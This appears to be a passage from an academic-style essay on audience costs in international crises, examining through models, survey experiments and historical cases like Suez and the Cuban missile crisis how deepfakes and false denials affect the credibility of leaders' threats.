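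In a democracy, voters have to rely on the news. When reports rarely expose bad policies, a leader whom voters distrust continues a bad policy about 12 per cent of the time in Slantchev's example, and a leader they trust almost always does. When reports are very accurate, the figure stays below about 5 per cent even for the most trusted leader. Slantchev concludes that leaders can generate greater audience costs when the media are freer from political interference, and that popular leaders in countries with a weak press are the least able to generate them. His example of how news reports can discredit a leader's account is Argentina's military government. After newspapers reported in June 1982 that the garrison on the Falkland Islands had surrendered, General Galtieri insisted that Argentina had lost only a battle, but he fell from power within days.

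Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that a leader who controls the media gains flexibility at home but finds it harder to persuade foreign leaders that backing down would hurt him politically. A leader whose voters accept any denial is in a similar position, even if the press is free.

In Slantchev's model, everyone knows what the leader did, and news reports concern how the policy turned out. When statements can be forged, reporters must also establish what the leader said. Any leader who has retreated from a threat would like voters to think he never made it, so by Slantchev's reasoning they should give a bare denial little weight and listen to reporters who were in the room. Experiments suggest that real voters give denials more weight than this.

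### When voters are unsure who made the threat

Let a be the audience cost of backing down from a threat that everyone attributes to the leader, and let q now be the chance that the public attributes the threat to him. His expected audience cost of backing down is then qa instead of a.

Suppose a leader loses 10 (a) if he retreats from a threat that the public holds him to, and 8 if he goes to war. If everyone knows he made the threat, he will fight if the adversary resists, because retreating would be worse. If the chance that the public holds him to it (q) is 0.5, he loses only 5 on average by retreating, so he will retreat. He will fight only if q is above 0.8.

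Bluffing also becomes more attractive as q, the probability that the public attributes a threat to the leader, falls. Suppose a threat wins a concession worth 6 half of the time, and the leader abandons it the other half, with a penalty of 10 if the public attributes it to him. If q is 1, the bluff brings him 3 − 5, or −2 on average. If q is 0.5, it brings him 3 − 2.5, or +0.5.

| Chance of attribution (q) | Average cost of backing down | Does a leader who values war at −8 fight if challenged? | Average gain from the bluff | Bluff pays if the adversary concedes more often than |
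|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | −2 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 8 | Indifferent | −1 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 6 | No | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | No | +0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2 | No | +2 | 25% |

The last column is included because an adversary that meets more bluffs will concede less often. That reduces the gain from bluffing, but it also hurts leaders who mean their threats, as forgery did in the model of the target's beliefs.

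A leader who means a threat can compensate for doubt about whether he made it by putting more at stake. If half the public attributes the threat to him (q = 0.5), staking 20 binds him as tightly as staking 10 would if everyone did. He can also raise q by making the threat live in parliament and having his ministers repeat it. A leader who wants a way out would rather make the threat in a written post or a leaked call, so the adversary can infer something about a leader's intentions from the channel he chooses.

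The adversary also has to estimate q, and a wrong estimate can cause a war. Suppose voters are 90 per cent sure the threat is genuine, so the leader would lose 9 by retreating and will fight. If the adversary thinks voters would accept a denial and puts q at 0.5, it will expect him to retreat and will resist.

Voters who see through a false denial might also punish the leader for lying. If this adds a penalty d, a leader who retreats loses q(a + d) on average. With q at 0.5, d would have to be more than 6 to bind the leader who values war at −8.

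How far q can fall depends on how common convincing forgeries are. Suppose 100 threats are attributed to leaders, and leaders back down from half of the real ones. Every leader who backs down denies having made the threat, as does every victim of a forgery, and voters have no evidence beyond the denial. If 2 of the threats are forgeries, 49 of the 51 denials are false, so q is 0.96 and denying achieves almost nothing. With 20 forgeries, 40 of the 60 denials are false and q is 0.67. With 50 forgeries, 25 of the 75 denials are false, so q is 0.33 and the bluff earns 1.3 on average.

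A leader can therefore profit from false denials only if enough other denials are true, and each additional liar reduces that profit for the others. With 20 forgeries, q is 0.33 if a quarter of the retreating leaders lie and 0.67 if all of them do. Real voters also have other evidence, such as who published the recording and whether reporters were present, so q should be higher for well-documented threats than in this example.

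### False denials in experiments

At least one leader has talked openly about blaming AI. On 2 September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing things out of an upper window of the White House. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that he called it probably AI-generated, although his staff had already confirmed it was real. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the White House had told several news outlets that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Trump then added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so* notes that Venezuela's communications minister questioned whether a video was real on the same day. Nothing important depended on the White House video, and Trump may have been half joking. Still, a foreign government has reason to consider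 the remark when judging whether he could disown a recorded threat.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test of whether such claims work, a set of five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of an insensitive or embarrassing remark that one of four former politicians, two from each party, had really made. Most read about the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched a video of it. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two invented denials. One denial stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

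Both denials worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with silence in the combined experiments. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a denial.

When politicians denied video reports, three of the four tests found no significant gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: more people had heard of deepfakes by then (the share who hadn't fell from 22 to 8 per cent between the two video experiments), an election had just heightened party feeling, and the participants came from a different survey company. They also note that the denials of written and video reports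 differed in wording. A politician shown in a video had to claim that someone had fabricated it, which may be harder to believe than a claim that a written story is false.

In the fifth experiment, which used only written reports, 44 per cent of participants who saw no response believed that the politician "really said" the words, compared with 36 per cent of those who read one denial and 35 per cent of those who read the other. The earlier experiments used vaguer questions about belief and mostly found no clear effect. If a denial had the same proportional effect on a threat that everyone had attributed to the leader, q would fall from 1 to about 0.8. The leader who values war at −8 would still narrowly prefer to fight, and the bluff would still lose about 1 on average. This conversion from offensive remarks to threats is rough, but it suggests that a single denial has less effect than the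 assumption of q = 0.5 implies.

Every participant learned of a scandal, so the experiments couldn't measure how much support was lost to the scandal itself, or what fraction of that loss a denial restored.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the existence of fakes. In the third experiment, calling the story misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians could always deny things, and perhaps they gained as much from it before deepfakes. But Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they used to, which their design couldn't test.

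The politicians lost little support by lying. The second experiment added a fact-check that rejected the denial. This erased the gain in support, which was small and only borderline significant in that experiment, but left support about where it would have been had the politician said nothing. In the model's terms, d was close to zero. Voters from the opposing party did not punish the denials either, and became somewhat more supportive. A real leader would face reporters who kept returning to the lie, so these experiments may understate d.

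Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a false denial can work against video too. Their experiment, from early 2024, had 182 participants after exclusions, nearly two thirds of them students, recruited through German-language social media and a survey platform. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words, with the suggestion that the legislator was drunk, and then read an invented apology or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake.

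On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two legislators scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they claimed a deepfake, and both scored 3.0 when they apologised. Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip. The average rating on that question, where 4 meant undecided, rose from 4.1 to 5.2 for one legislator and from 3.3 to 4.1 for the other.

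The difference from the American results is smaller than it looks because the studies used different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology that admitted to being drunk at work. The gap Grohmann and colleagues found therefore combines the benefit of denying with the harm of admitting, and the two cannot be separated without a silent group. Their own analysis supports this reading, since only about 0.20 of the total gain of 1.22 points came through the belief that the clip was fake. They acknowledge the missing comparison but defend the choice of an apology, because before deepfakes a politician caught on camera could hardly deny the footage.

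Several other differences could matter. The German participants didn't know the legislators and couldn't vote for them, whereas Americans saw somewhat familiar clips in half of the earlier video tests, and familiarity may make a clip harder to dismiss. The German study measured impressions of leadership ability, to which drunkenness is directly relevant, rather than willingness to support or vote for someone. It also took place later, when more people expected to encounter deepfakes. Video may be losing its advantage over text, but a study of 182 people without a silent group can't establish that.

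*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) tested denials from a supposed fact-checker. Participants saw a genuine political speech about the European Union's Green Deal and a bogus fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. The study had two rounds three days apart, and 788 participants completed both. Both labels made the speech less credible, an effect that lasted three days and also appeared when the label came three days after the speech. Participants found the deepfake label less believable than the "inaccurate" label, and neither changed their views on the policy.

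Two of those findings matter for threats. A leader who backs down usually does so days or weeks after making the threat, so it helps him if a late denial can still work. And because voters were readier to believe the milder accusation, he may do better to say that reporters misquoted or mistranslated him than to say that someone fabricated his face and voice. The milder excuse is older than AI, and technical proof that a recording is authentic does not fully answer it.

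Outside the laboratory, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines the case of Ardol, a public figure in Sudan who posted that a recording was an AI fake. He argued that his opponents could have made it from publicly available samples of his voice. Most of the commenters the study analysed rejected the claim because they thought AI at the time could not produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and the argument from jargon will weaken as AI models improve. Still, commenters who knew the jokes and jargon could judge the recording by its content, and voters can do the same with a threat that fits what their leader has been saying for months.

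### Would a false denial work for a threat?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a leader can disown a threat against another country. Threats differ from offensive remarks in some ways that could make them easier to disown and in others that could make them harder.

Public threats are usually deliberate. A leader who wants an adversary to hear a threat makes it in front of cameras, publishes the text, and sends ministers to repeat it, which leaves more evidence than one awkward clip. He also can't deny the threat while he still hopes to gain from it, because the adversary would hear the denial too. If he answers questions about the threat for three weeks, then backs down and calls it fake, voters can reasonably ask why he didn't say so on the first day. A bluffer is therefore in a much harder position than the politicians in the experiments, who denied their remarks almost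 immediately.

On the other hand, voters may want to believe a leader who says his threat was forged. They object to an offensive remark itself, but they object to a broken threat only because the leader didn't act on it, and many may be relieved that he didn't. Slantchev observes that in most crises the public is more likely to oppose escalation than to demand it. People who never wanted the war have little reason to dispute an excuse for avoiding it. Party loyalty could also help him. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party, though the difference was not significant among the more attentive participants. A leader's supporters have the most approval to withdraw, so if they are also the readiest to accept a denial, the audience cost shrinks in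 the group where it should have been largest.

A direct test would be simple to run. One group would read about a leader who stays out of a foreign conflict, a second about a leader who threatens to intervene and then backs down, and a third about a leader who does the same but says the recording of the threat was fake. The audience cost is the drop in approval from the first group to the second. The third group would show directly what share of that drop a denial can reverse, which the existing experiments can't.

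### Threats the leader never made

A forged threat can create an audience cost that the leader did not choose. Suppose war is worth −4 to him, he has said nothing, and he means to concede, which would lose him nothing at home. Then a forged threat appears, and there is a 0.5 chance that voters attribute it to him. He would lose 10 by breaking the threat if voters were sure it was his, so his expected loss from conceding is now 5, and he prefers to fight. A forger who wanted a war between two states would gain from this, even if both governments knew that the threat was fake.

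Experiments with deepfakes of politicians suggest that a forgery can do harm even when most viewers doubt it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, who surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021. Some watched a genuine speech, while others watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, or in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, seemed to attack immigrants.

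Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians fell anyway, most of all among people who had liked the politician beforehand. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, found that a deepfake with plausible words was much more credible than deepfakes with implausible words, but the implausible deepfakes did more harm to the politician. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports on an Irish study in which an undergraduate's deepfakes made viewers less willing to vote for the politicians they targeted, but not consistently more so than the same falsehoods in plain text.

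These experiments measured the harm that the words themselves do to a leader, whether he goes on to fight or concede. In Fearon's terms, a forger who does only this harm sinks a cost on the leader's behalf without tying his hands. Only voters who hold him to the threat can tie his hands, and in the model that requires a substantial chance of attribution.

A forger who wants to bind a leader therefore needs plausible words, such as a slightly stronger version of what the leader already says. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 people to write down their thoughts about one of three deepfakes of Pelosi. When the words were implausible, many doubted the footage. When she seemed to call for the two parties to come closer together, as she had often done, those who distrusted the video mostly accepted that she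 had said it but thought she was insincere. Voters who react to a forged threat in this way believe the leader made it, and if he then does nothing, he will confirm their suspicion that he was bluffing.

The fakes in the 2021 study had visible glitches and used voice actors. Current tools leave fewer clues, so viewers today would probably believe a plausible forgery more often than those participants did. The damage faded within a week, but that may not help a leader much, since an ultimatum can expire sooner.

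### When another country's voters believe the threat

A forged threat can also change what the public in the threatened country will accept. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) asked 2,500 American adults in 2012 about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In one version, Russia's leader said the area was Russian by right and that Russia would defend its rights on the battlefield if necessary. In the other, he called for negotiations. Participants then learned that the dispute had ended either in one of eleven divisions of the territory or in a war that one side won, with about 1,500 deaths on each side, and said whether they approved of how the American president had handled it.

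The most popular outcome was an equal split, with 80 per cent approval, and approval fell when the United States received more than half. When the United States received less than half of the territory, aggressive Russian words lowered average approval to 31.5 per cent, from 38.2 per cent after moderate words. They also raised approval of a war that the United States won from 28 to 46 per cent, mainly because Democrats became much more favourable to it.

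Gottfried and Trager calculated what this would mean for a president who cared only about approval. If he had spoken moderately, he would never do better by going to war. If he had spoken aggressively and Russia offered only 20 per cent of the territory, he would do better by fighting as long as his chance of victory was at least 40 per cent. If Russia offered 30 per cent, his chance would have to be more than 81 per cent. Real presidents also care about other things, such as soldiers' lives, so the calculation describes one source of pressure on them and does not predict their decisions.

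The participants took the Russian statement as genuine. A forged statement should have the same effect if voters believe it as readily, though the experiment did not test this. Even if their government established within an hour that the foreign leader never said it, the president would still have to defend a compromise to people who thought he was giving in to a threat. The foreign leader would face no audience cost for words his own public had never heard. The pressure would fall entirely on the government that received the threat, the reverse of what happens when a leader ties his own hands.

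Governments already try to avoid seeming to yield to threats. Gottfried and Trager recall that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but not if the trade would look like a concession to aggressive Soviet diplomacy. The Americans told the Soviets that the deal was off if they mentioned it in public. A forger who fabricates a demand by a foreign leader can make an existing offer look like such a concession, and the government may then withdraw it.

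### When a true denial looks like a retreat

A leader can deny a forged threat, but a true denial sounds just like a false one. Schiff and colleagues warn that voters who disbelieve politicians when they call real videos fake may also disbelieve them when the videos are fake. If the public keeps believing a video after a leader denies it, the leader is held to real threats but can also be held to convincing forgeries. If the public readily accepted denials, leaders would be better protected from forgeries but could more easily back out of real threats.

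A true denial can also look like backing down. Suppose a forged threat circulates on Monday, the other state puts its forces on alert on Tuesday, and the leader says on Wednesday that he never made the threat. Voters who believed the forgery and liked it will think he lost his nerve. Gottfried and Trager argue that people resent a concession more when it follows an aggressive threat, because it then looks imposed by the other side. They did not test denials, but a denial that follows a foreign show of force may look imposed in the same way. A denial issued within hours, before the other state has reacted, can't look like a response to pressure, but a leader might not manage that if his staff need a day to find out whether he said something similar in private.

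Even a truthful denial may make the adversary think a leader is less likely to be resolved. Suppose that it thinks 30 leaders in 100 are resolved, as in the earlier model, and that all 100 are victims of forged threats. If 20 of the resolved leaders publicly adopt the threats as their own, while the other 10 and all 70 unresolved leaders deny them, then only 10 of the 80 leaders who issue denials are resolved. The adversary then puts the chance that a leader who denies a threat is resolved at 12.5 per cent, down from 30 per cent. If no leader ever adopted a forgery, a denial would reveal nothing, and the chance would stay at 30 per cent.

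A forged threat is most awkward for leaders who have been deliberately vague about what they would fight for. If such a leader says "I never said we would defend the island," people are likely to ask whether he would. A resolved leader can answer by denying the forged words and announcing a real threat in their place, preferably live and in front of foreign reporters. He then commits himself in words he chose. An unresolved leader can do the same only by taking on an audience cost he would rather avoid, so an adversary should draw different conclusions from a bare denial and a denial with a threat attached. A leader who benefits from the ambiguity has to choose between giving it up and leaving the forged statement unchallenged.

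## How much credibility did public threats have before AI forgery?

Forgery can only take away credibility that public threats already had. If voters rarely punished leaders for empty threats, or if foreign governments never expected them to, forged speeches and false denials would do little harm to signalling between states. Political scientists have looked for this punishment, known as audience costs, in surveys, statistics on disputes and diplomatic records. The surveys show a clear penalty for empty threats, but scholars who study real crises have had great trouble finding one.

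### The penalty in surveys

In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz published an experiment that many researchers have since copied. His American participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another he threatened to send troops, the invasion continued, and he sent none. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

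*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment on 2,226 Americans in the summer of 2014, which measured a larger penalty. Approval of how the president handled the crisis was 51 per cent among those who read that he had stayed out as promised and 29 per cent among those who read that he had threatened and backed down. The participants came from an online marketplace and were younger, more educated and more often male than Americans overall, but the results were similar across subgroups.

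In early 2023 researchers ran a version of the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 2,000 people in each country. An empty threat reduced approval in all seven, although the average effect was about half as large as in the original American study.

Fearon's contest also requires the penalty for backing down to grow as a leader escalates, and the evidence for this is mixed. Tomz found a larger penalty once fighting had begun, but a show of force before any fighting did not increase the penalty beyond that for a verbal threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, varied the wording of the threat instead, and found that presidents lost more approval for abandoning a specific threat than a vague one. They also measured approval after wars, which Tomz had not done, and found that the penalty for backing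 down could become so large that a president who cared only about approval would rather fight a war he was going to lose.

A forgery meant to bind a leader should therefore be plausible and specific, with a place and a deadline. But specific words are also easier for the leader's staff to check against what he has said.

Participants in all these experiments read, as fact, that the president had made the threat. The results therefore measure the audience cost when attribution is certain, which is an upper limit on the cost a leader would face if voters doubted that the threat was real.

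### What voters are punishing

Unlike a president who stays out, one who threatens war and then retreats has both made a threat and broken his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two in an experiment and found that voters can punish a leader for each. They call the punishment for making the threat a belligerence cost. They concluded that experiments like Tomz's may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two punishments varies considerably with which voters a leader depends on. Hawks tend to worry about what inconsistency does to their country's reputation, while doves worry as much about the effect of belligerence.

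A leader's hands are tied only by the cost of breaking their word. If, to use an invented split, 9 of the 22 points in Levy and colleagues' experiment came from dislike of the threat and 13 from the broken word, the 9 would be a sunk cost and only the 13 would give the president a reason to fight.

*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* adds a third source of lost approval, the impression that the leader is incompetent because he did not get the result voters wanted. In its experiments, this reduced approval more than either inconsistency or belligerence did. The experiments also suggest that reading about a threat changes what participants expect to happen, which biases the older estimates. Voters may disapprove of a president for a bad result whether or not they believe he made the threat, so a successful disavowal would not restore all the lost approval.

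Long before deepfakes, leaders could also excuse backing down by citing new information. Levy and colleagues told some participants that the president had backed down after receiving new information that intervention was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval rose to 65 per cent, 14 points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the start. A follow-up survey found that new intelligence and expert agreement each raised approval on their own. The 14-point advantage is probably larger than a real president would get, because participants read about the new information in a neutral account, whereas he would have to convince people of it while his opponents called it a pretext.

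Still, the excuse that circumstances have changed has worked in practice. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. A leader who can use this excuse has less need to claim that his threat was faked, and he avoids the risk that someone who was in the room will contradict him. For many retreats, then, the liar's dividend adds little to the options a leader already had.

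### The search for penalties in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They studied most closely the cases that should have favoured the theory that publics punish leaders for empty threats, such as those with a clear ultimatum. The best evidence would have been a public that opposed using force but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through, and they found no clear case of this.

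They suggest four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that commit them unambiguously, because they want to learn more about the adversary before they decide. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier speech. They also care about national honour, whether or not anyone has issued a threat. Finally, authoritarian governments don't reason about democratic politics the way the theory requires.

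Older research supports the first reason. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that created a new commitment. Governments warned of "grave consequences" much more often than they named a military response, and they left themselves loopholes. A leader could later say that the adversary's action was not the kind he had meant, or that a minor sanction had fulfilled the threat.

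The Suez crisis of 1956 is the clearest exception to this caution, and its outcome counts against the theory. On 30 October, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to withdraw their forces from the Suez Canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then accepted a ceasefire on 6 November under American financial pressure.

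British voters do not seem to have punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, for his broken threat. In a poll taken days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of the public agreed with how he had handled the situation. In December, 53 per cent thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire and 34 per cent thought the operation should have continued. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, although some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go, and his party won a bigger majority in 1959. In France, the share of people satisfied with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent the following March.

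The reason seems to be that the public had never wanted the ultimatum. In September, 49 per cent of Britons opposed threatening to send troops and 34 per cent were in favour. Britain did partly carry out its threat, but Snyder and Borghard argue that, on Tomz's evidence, a half-hearted use of force should have made the penalty worse.

President Carter lost popularity over his handling of the Iran hostage crisis, in which Iranian students held American diplomats captive from November 1979. But by January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action, and he did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. Voters who wanted him to be tougher would have been disappointed whether or not he had made a threat, so his fall in popularity can't be blamed on a broken threat.

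### The penalty that leaders avoid

Defenders of the theory, notably the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, reply that leaders who would face heavy penalties for an empty threat don't make one, so those penalties never appear in the record. Suppose half of all leaders would lose 20 points by breaking a threat and the other half would lose 2. If only the second group bluffs, a researcher who examines every broken threat will find an average penalty of 2 points and conclude that audience costs are trivial, even though the 20-point penalty deters the first group from bluffing.

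Snyder and Borghard accept that this could happen but think the argument goes too far. They argue that a threat ties a leader's hands only if he risks punishment, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, so researchers can observe what follows. But the leaders who fail are likely to be those who expected to go unpunished, which weakens the second point. Eden, for example, knew or could have known that most voters didn't want a war over the canal.

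The selection argument can account for missing punishments, but evidence about the adversary's thinking is harder to explain away. Fearon cited President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba as an example of a leader creating audience costs, and the Soviet Union did back down. If the theory is right, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, should have noticed that Kennedy could no longer retreat without political damage at home. But Khrushchev does not seem to have given much weight to American domestic politics. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined this and about a dozen other great-power crises, and found little sign that audience costs played an important part in any of them.

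Nasser, Egypt's president, did follow British politics in 1956, but this made Eden's threat less believable to him. According to his adviser Mohammed Heikal, films of a large anti-war rally in Trafalgar Square led Nasser to cancel plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. A modern forger might influence an adversary's judgement as much by fabricating protests as by fabricating a speech.

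Because the penalty is hard to observe when leaders avoid it, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) tries to infer its size from how states behave. In the paper's model, two countries choose each month between peaceful, threatening and warlike actions, and the more hostile choice determines whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. During a dispute, a country incurs an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent does not. The paper then estimates the cost for each country that best explains its record in disputes from 1993 to 2007.

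They used the estimates to calculate, for every ordered pair of countries, what would happen if one country's audience costs rose. In 78 per cent of the pairs the country would stand firm more often, and in 75 per cent its opponent would concede more often. Knowing this, the country would start more disputes in 81 per cent of the pairs. But opponents would start fewer, and in two thirds of the pairs the long-run chance of a dispute would, on balance, fall. These results roughly match Fearon's predictions about audience costs.

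The estimates can't show that leaders' words create the cost of backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately take no position on where the cost comes from, so it may include anything that regularly makes retreat painful for a country. The estimates cover withdrawing troops as well as dropping a verbal threat, and forgery casts far less doubt on troop movements than on words.

One result does suggest that publicity matters. A free press can strongly increase a country's audience costs, as Slantchev's model had predicted. If the estimates measured only a general dislike of losing, a free press should matter less, although countries with a free press also differ from others in many ways. Where the press is free, leaders' words have more credibility to lose to forgery, but reporters can also more easily establish what a leader said.

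### Do democracies have an advantage?

If elections and a free press make empty threats politically damaging, threats by democracies should succeed more often than threats by other states. Early statistical studies seemed to confirm this. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the data from those studies and found that most of the cases did not involve a relevant threat. In 2012 they repeated the test with a data set compiled specifically to record military threats and found that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than those by other states.

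Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco describe democracy as a fair but underwhelming predictor of their estimated audience costs. Rivalry also matters, since democracies with a long-standing rival face audience costs about as high as those of autocracies whose laws provide for removing the leader, such as China. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters may give a leader more leeway when he escalates against a familiar enemy. If so, public threats against rivals, which get the most attention, may bind a leader least.

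Even if democracies do have an advantage, it depends on foreigners recognising it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this in October 2025 on 1,404 Americans, who were asked to imagine that a fictional Country A wanted the United States to give up a military base in a neighbouring state. In some versions Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others he made no threat. The participants guessed how Country A's own people would judge him.

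Participants expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. The expected penalty was 27.1 points if Country A was a democracy and 30.0 if it was a dictatorship, a difference well within what chance could produce. Before participants knew how the crisis ended, a threat also raised the share who thought an attack was likely, by 21.8 points if Country A was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship.

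These results conflict with the evidence on Khrushchev, possibly because of the method. Takei and colleagues asked people directly whether a foreign public would disapprove, and most could work out the answer. Khrushchev would have had to think of the question himself, in the middle of a nuclear crisis. Snyder and Borghard point to psychological research showing that people tend to see an adversary as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to its character instead of the pressures on it. An official who thinks this way might still believe a threat, but his reason would be that he considers the leader aggressive, so a doubtful recording would do less to change his mind.

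### Threats behind closed doors

Public threats can also make it harder for the other side's leader to give in, as Gottfried and Trager's experiment suggested. In Shuhei Kurizaki's 2007 model of secret diplomacy, a private threat lets the target yield without humiliation.

Suppose that the target would lose 12 from a war, 5 from giving in to a private threat and 9 from giving in to a public one. If it resists and the threatener is bluffing, it loses nothing. The target should give in to a private threat if it thinks the chance of war is above 5/12, or 42 per cent, but to a public one only if the chance is above 9/12, or 75 per cent. If a private threat leaves it 50 per cent sure that the threatener will fight, and a public threat leaves it 70 per cent sure, it will give in to the private threat and resist the public one, even though the public threat is more believable.

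A private threat therefore needs to be only moderately believable, and the military balance or the two governments' past dealings may be enough to make it that believable. If so, leaders who mean their threats have had an alternative to public commitment all along.

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, compared public and private messages using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western powers to leave West Berlin. According to Min's account of the project, they used text analysis and machine learning to turn the documents into data on private statements, public statements, public actions and the White House's assessments of the Soviet Union. Earlier scholars had relied on formal models and on selected cases, which left room for cherry-picking.

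Katagiri and Min concluded that actions shaped officials' perceptions more than words did, and that private messages were more precise than public ones. They argue that this is because officials receive far more information than they can use and must pick out the real signals. Public speeches serve many audiences, so a threat meant for Washington is mixed with remarks meant for allies and party members. AI forgery adds false statements to public messages that were already hard to interpret.

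The Berlin records are a limited test of audience costs. The speeches were Soviet, and under Fearon's theory public statements should carry the least weight when they come from a dictatorship that controls its press. The records also give no direct evidence of how Moscow read American speeches. They do show that one well-staffed government, in one of the most dangerous disputes of the Cold War, learned more from its adversary's actions than from its statements.

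*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely countries were to stand firm in hypothetical crises. Both public and private threats made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so slightly more. The participants saw a few clearly labelled facts about each crisis, without the clutter that Katagiri and Min think hampers public signals.

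### Promises of restraint

Governments also use public statements to reassure. Abraham Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and less than five months later his army attacked in Virginia. If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should punish a leader for breaking a promise of peace as well as for failing to carry out a threat.

Levy and colleagues found that people also penalised a president for promising to stay out and then intervening, though less severely than for making an empty threat. Approval was 53 per cent when he had threatened to intervene and did, and 41 per cent when he had promised to stay out but intervened. That 12-point penalty compares with 22 points for an empty threat, and it almost disappeared if he cited new information. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment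 in the summer of 2021, which again found a penalty for abandoning a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out.

Voters have even less reason to enforce a promise made to an enemy. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI systems to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that Americans would want to punish a president for breaking such a promise, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

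Foreign opinion may give public threats some of their credibility instead. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up could count as a breach of the country's earlier commitment to peace. This information cut the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The fall for Japan, an American ally, was 5 points and could have been due to chance. On other measures, such as willingness to work with the country's government, the penalty was no larger for China than for Japan.

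The participants probably knew little about either country's past commitments until the experiment told them. A forger could exploit the same ignorance by attributing a false pledge to a government, which would make an ordinary arms purchase look like a betrayal. A public that already distrusts that government would be the easiest to persuade.

### How much there was to lose

These disagreements matter for the model of the target's beliefs, which assumed that only resolved leaders threaten. That is true if audience costs are high enough to deter every bluff. If they are lower, some unresolved leaders will bluff, and a real recording of a threat is weaker evidence of resolve even without forgery. In the table, as before, 30 leaders in 100 are resolved, and the target concedes only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the leader is resolved. A forged threat appears in a fifth of the crises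 in which the leader has said nothing.

| Share of unresolved leaders who bluff | Belief after a threat, without forgery | Belief after a threat, with forgery | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.68 | Concedes either way |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.54 | Stops conceding |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.42 | Resists either way |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 | Resists either way |

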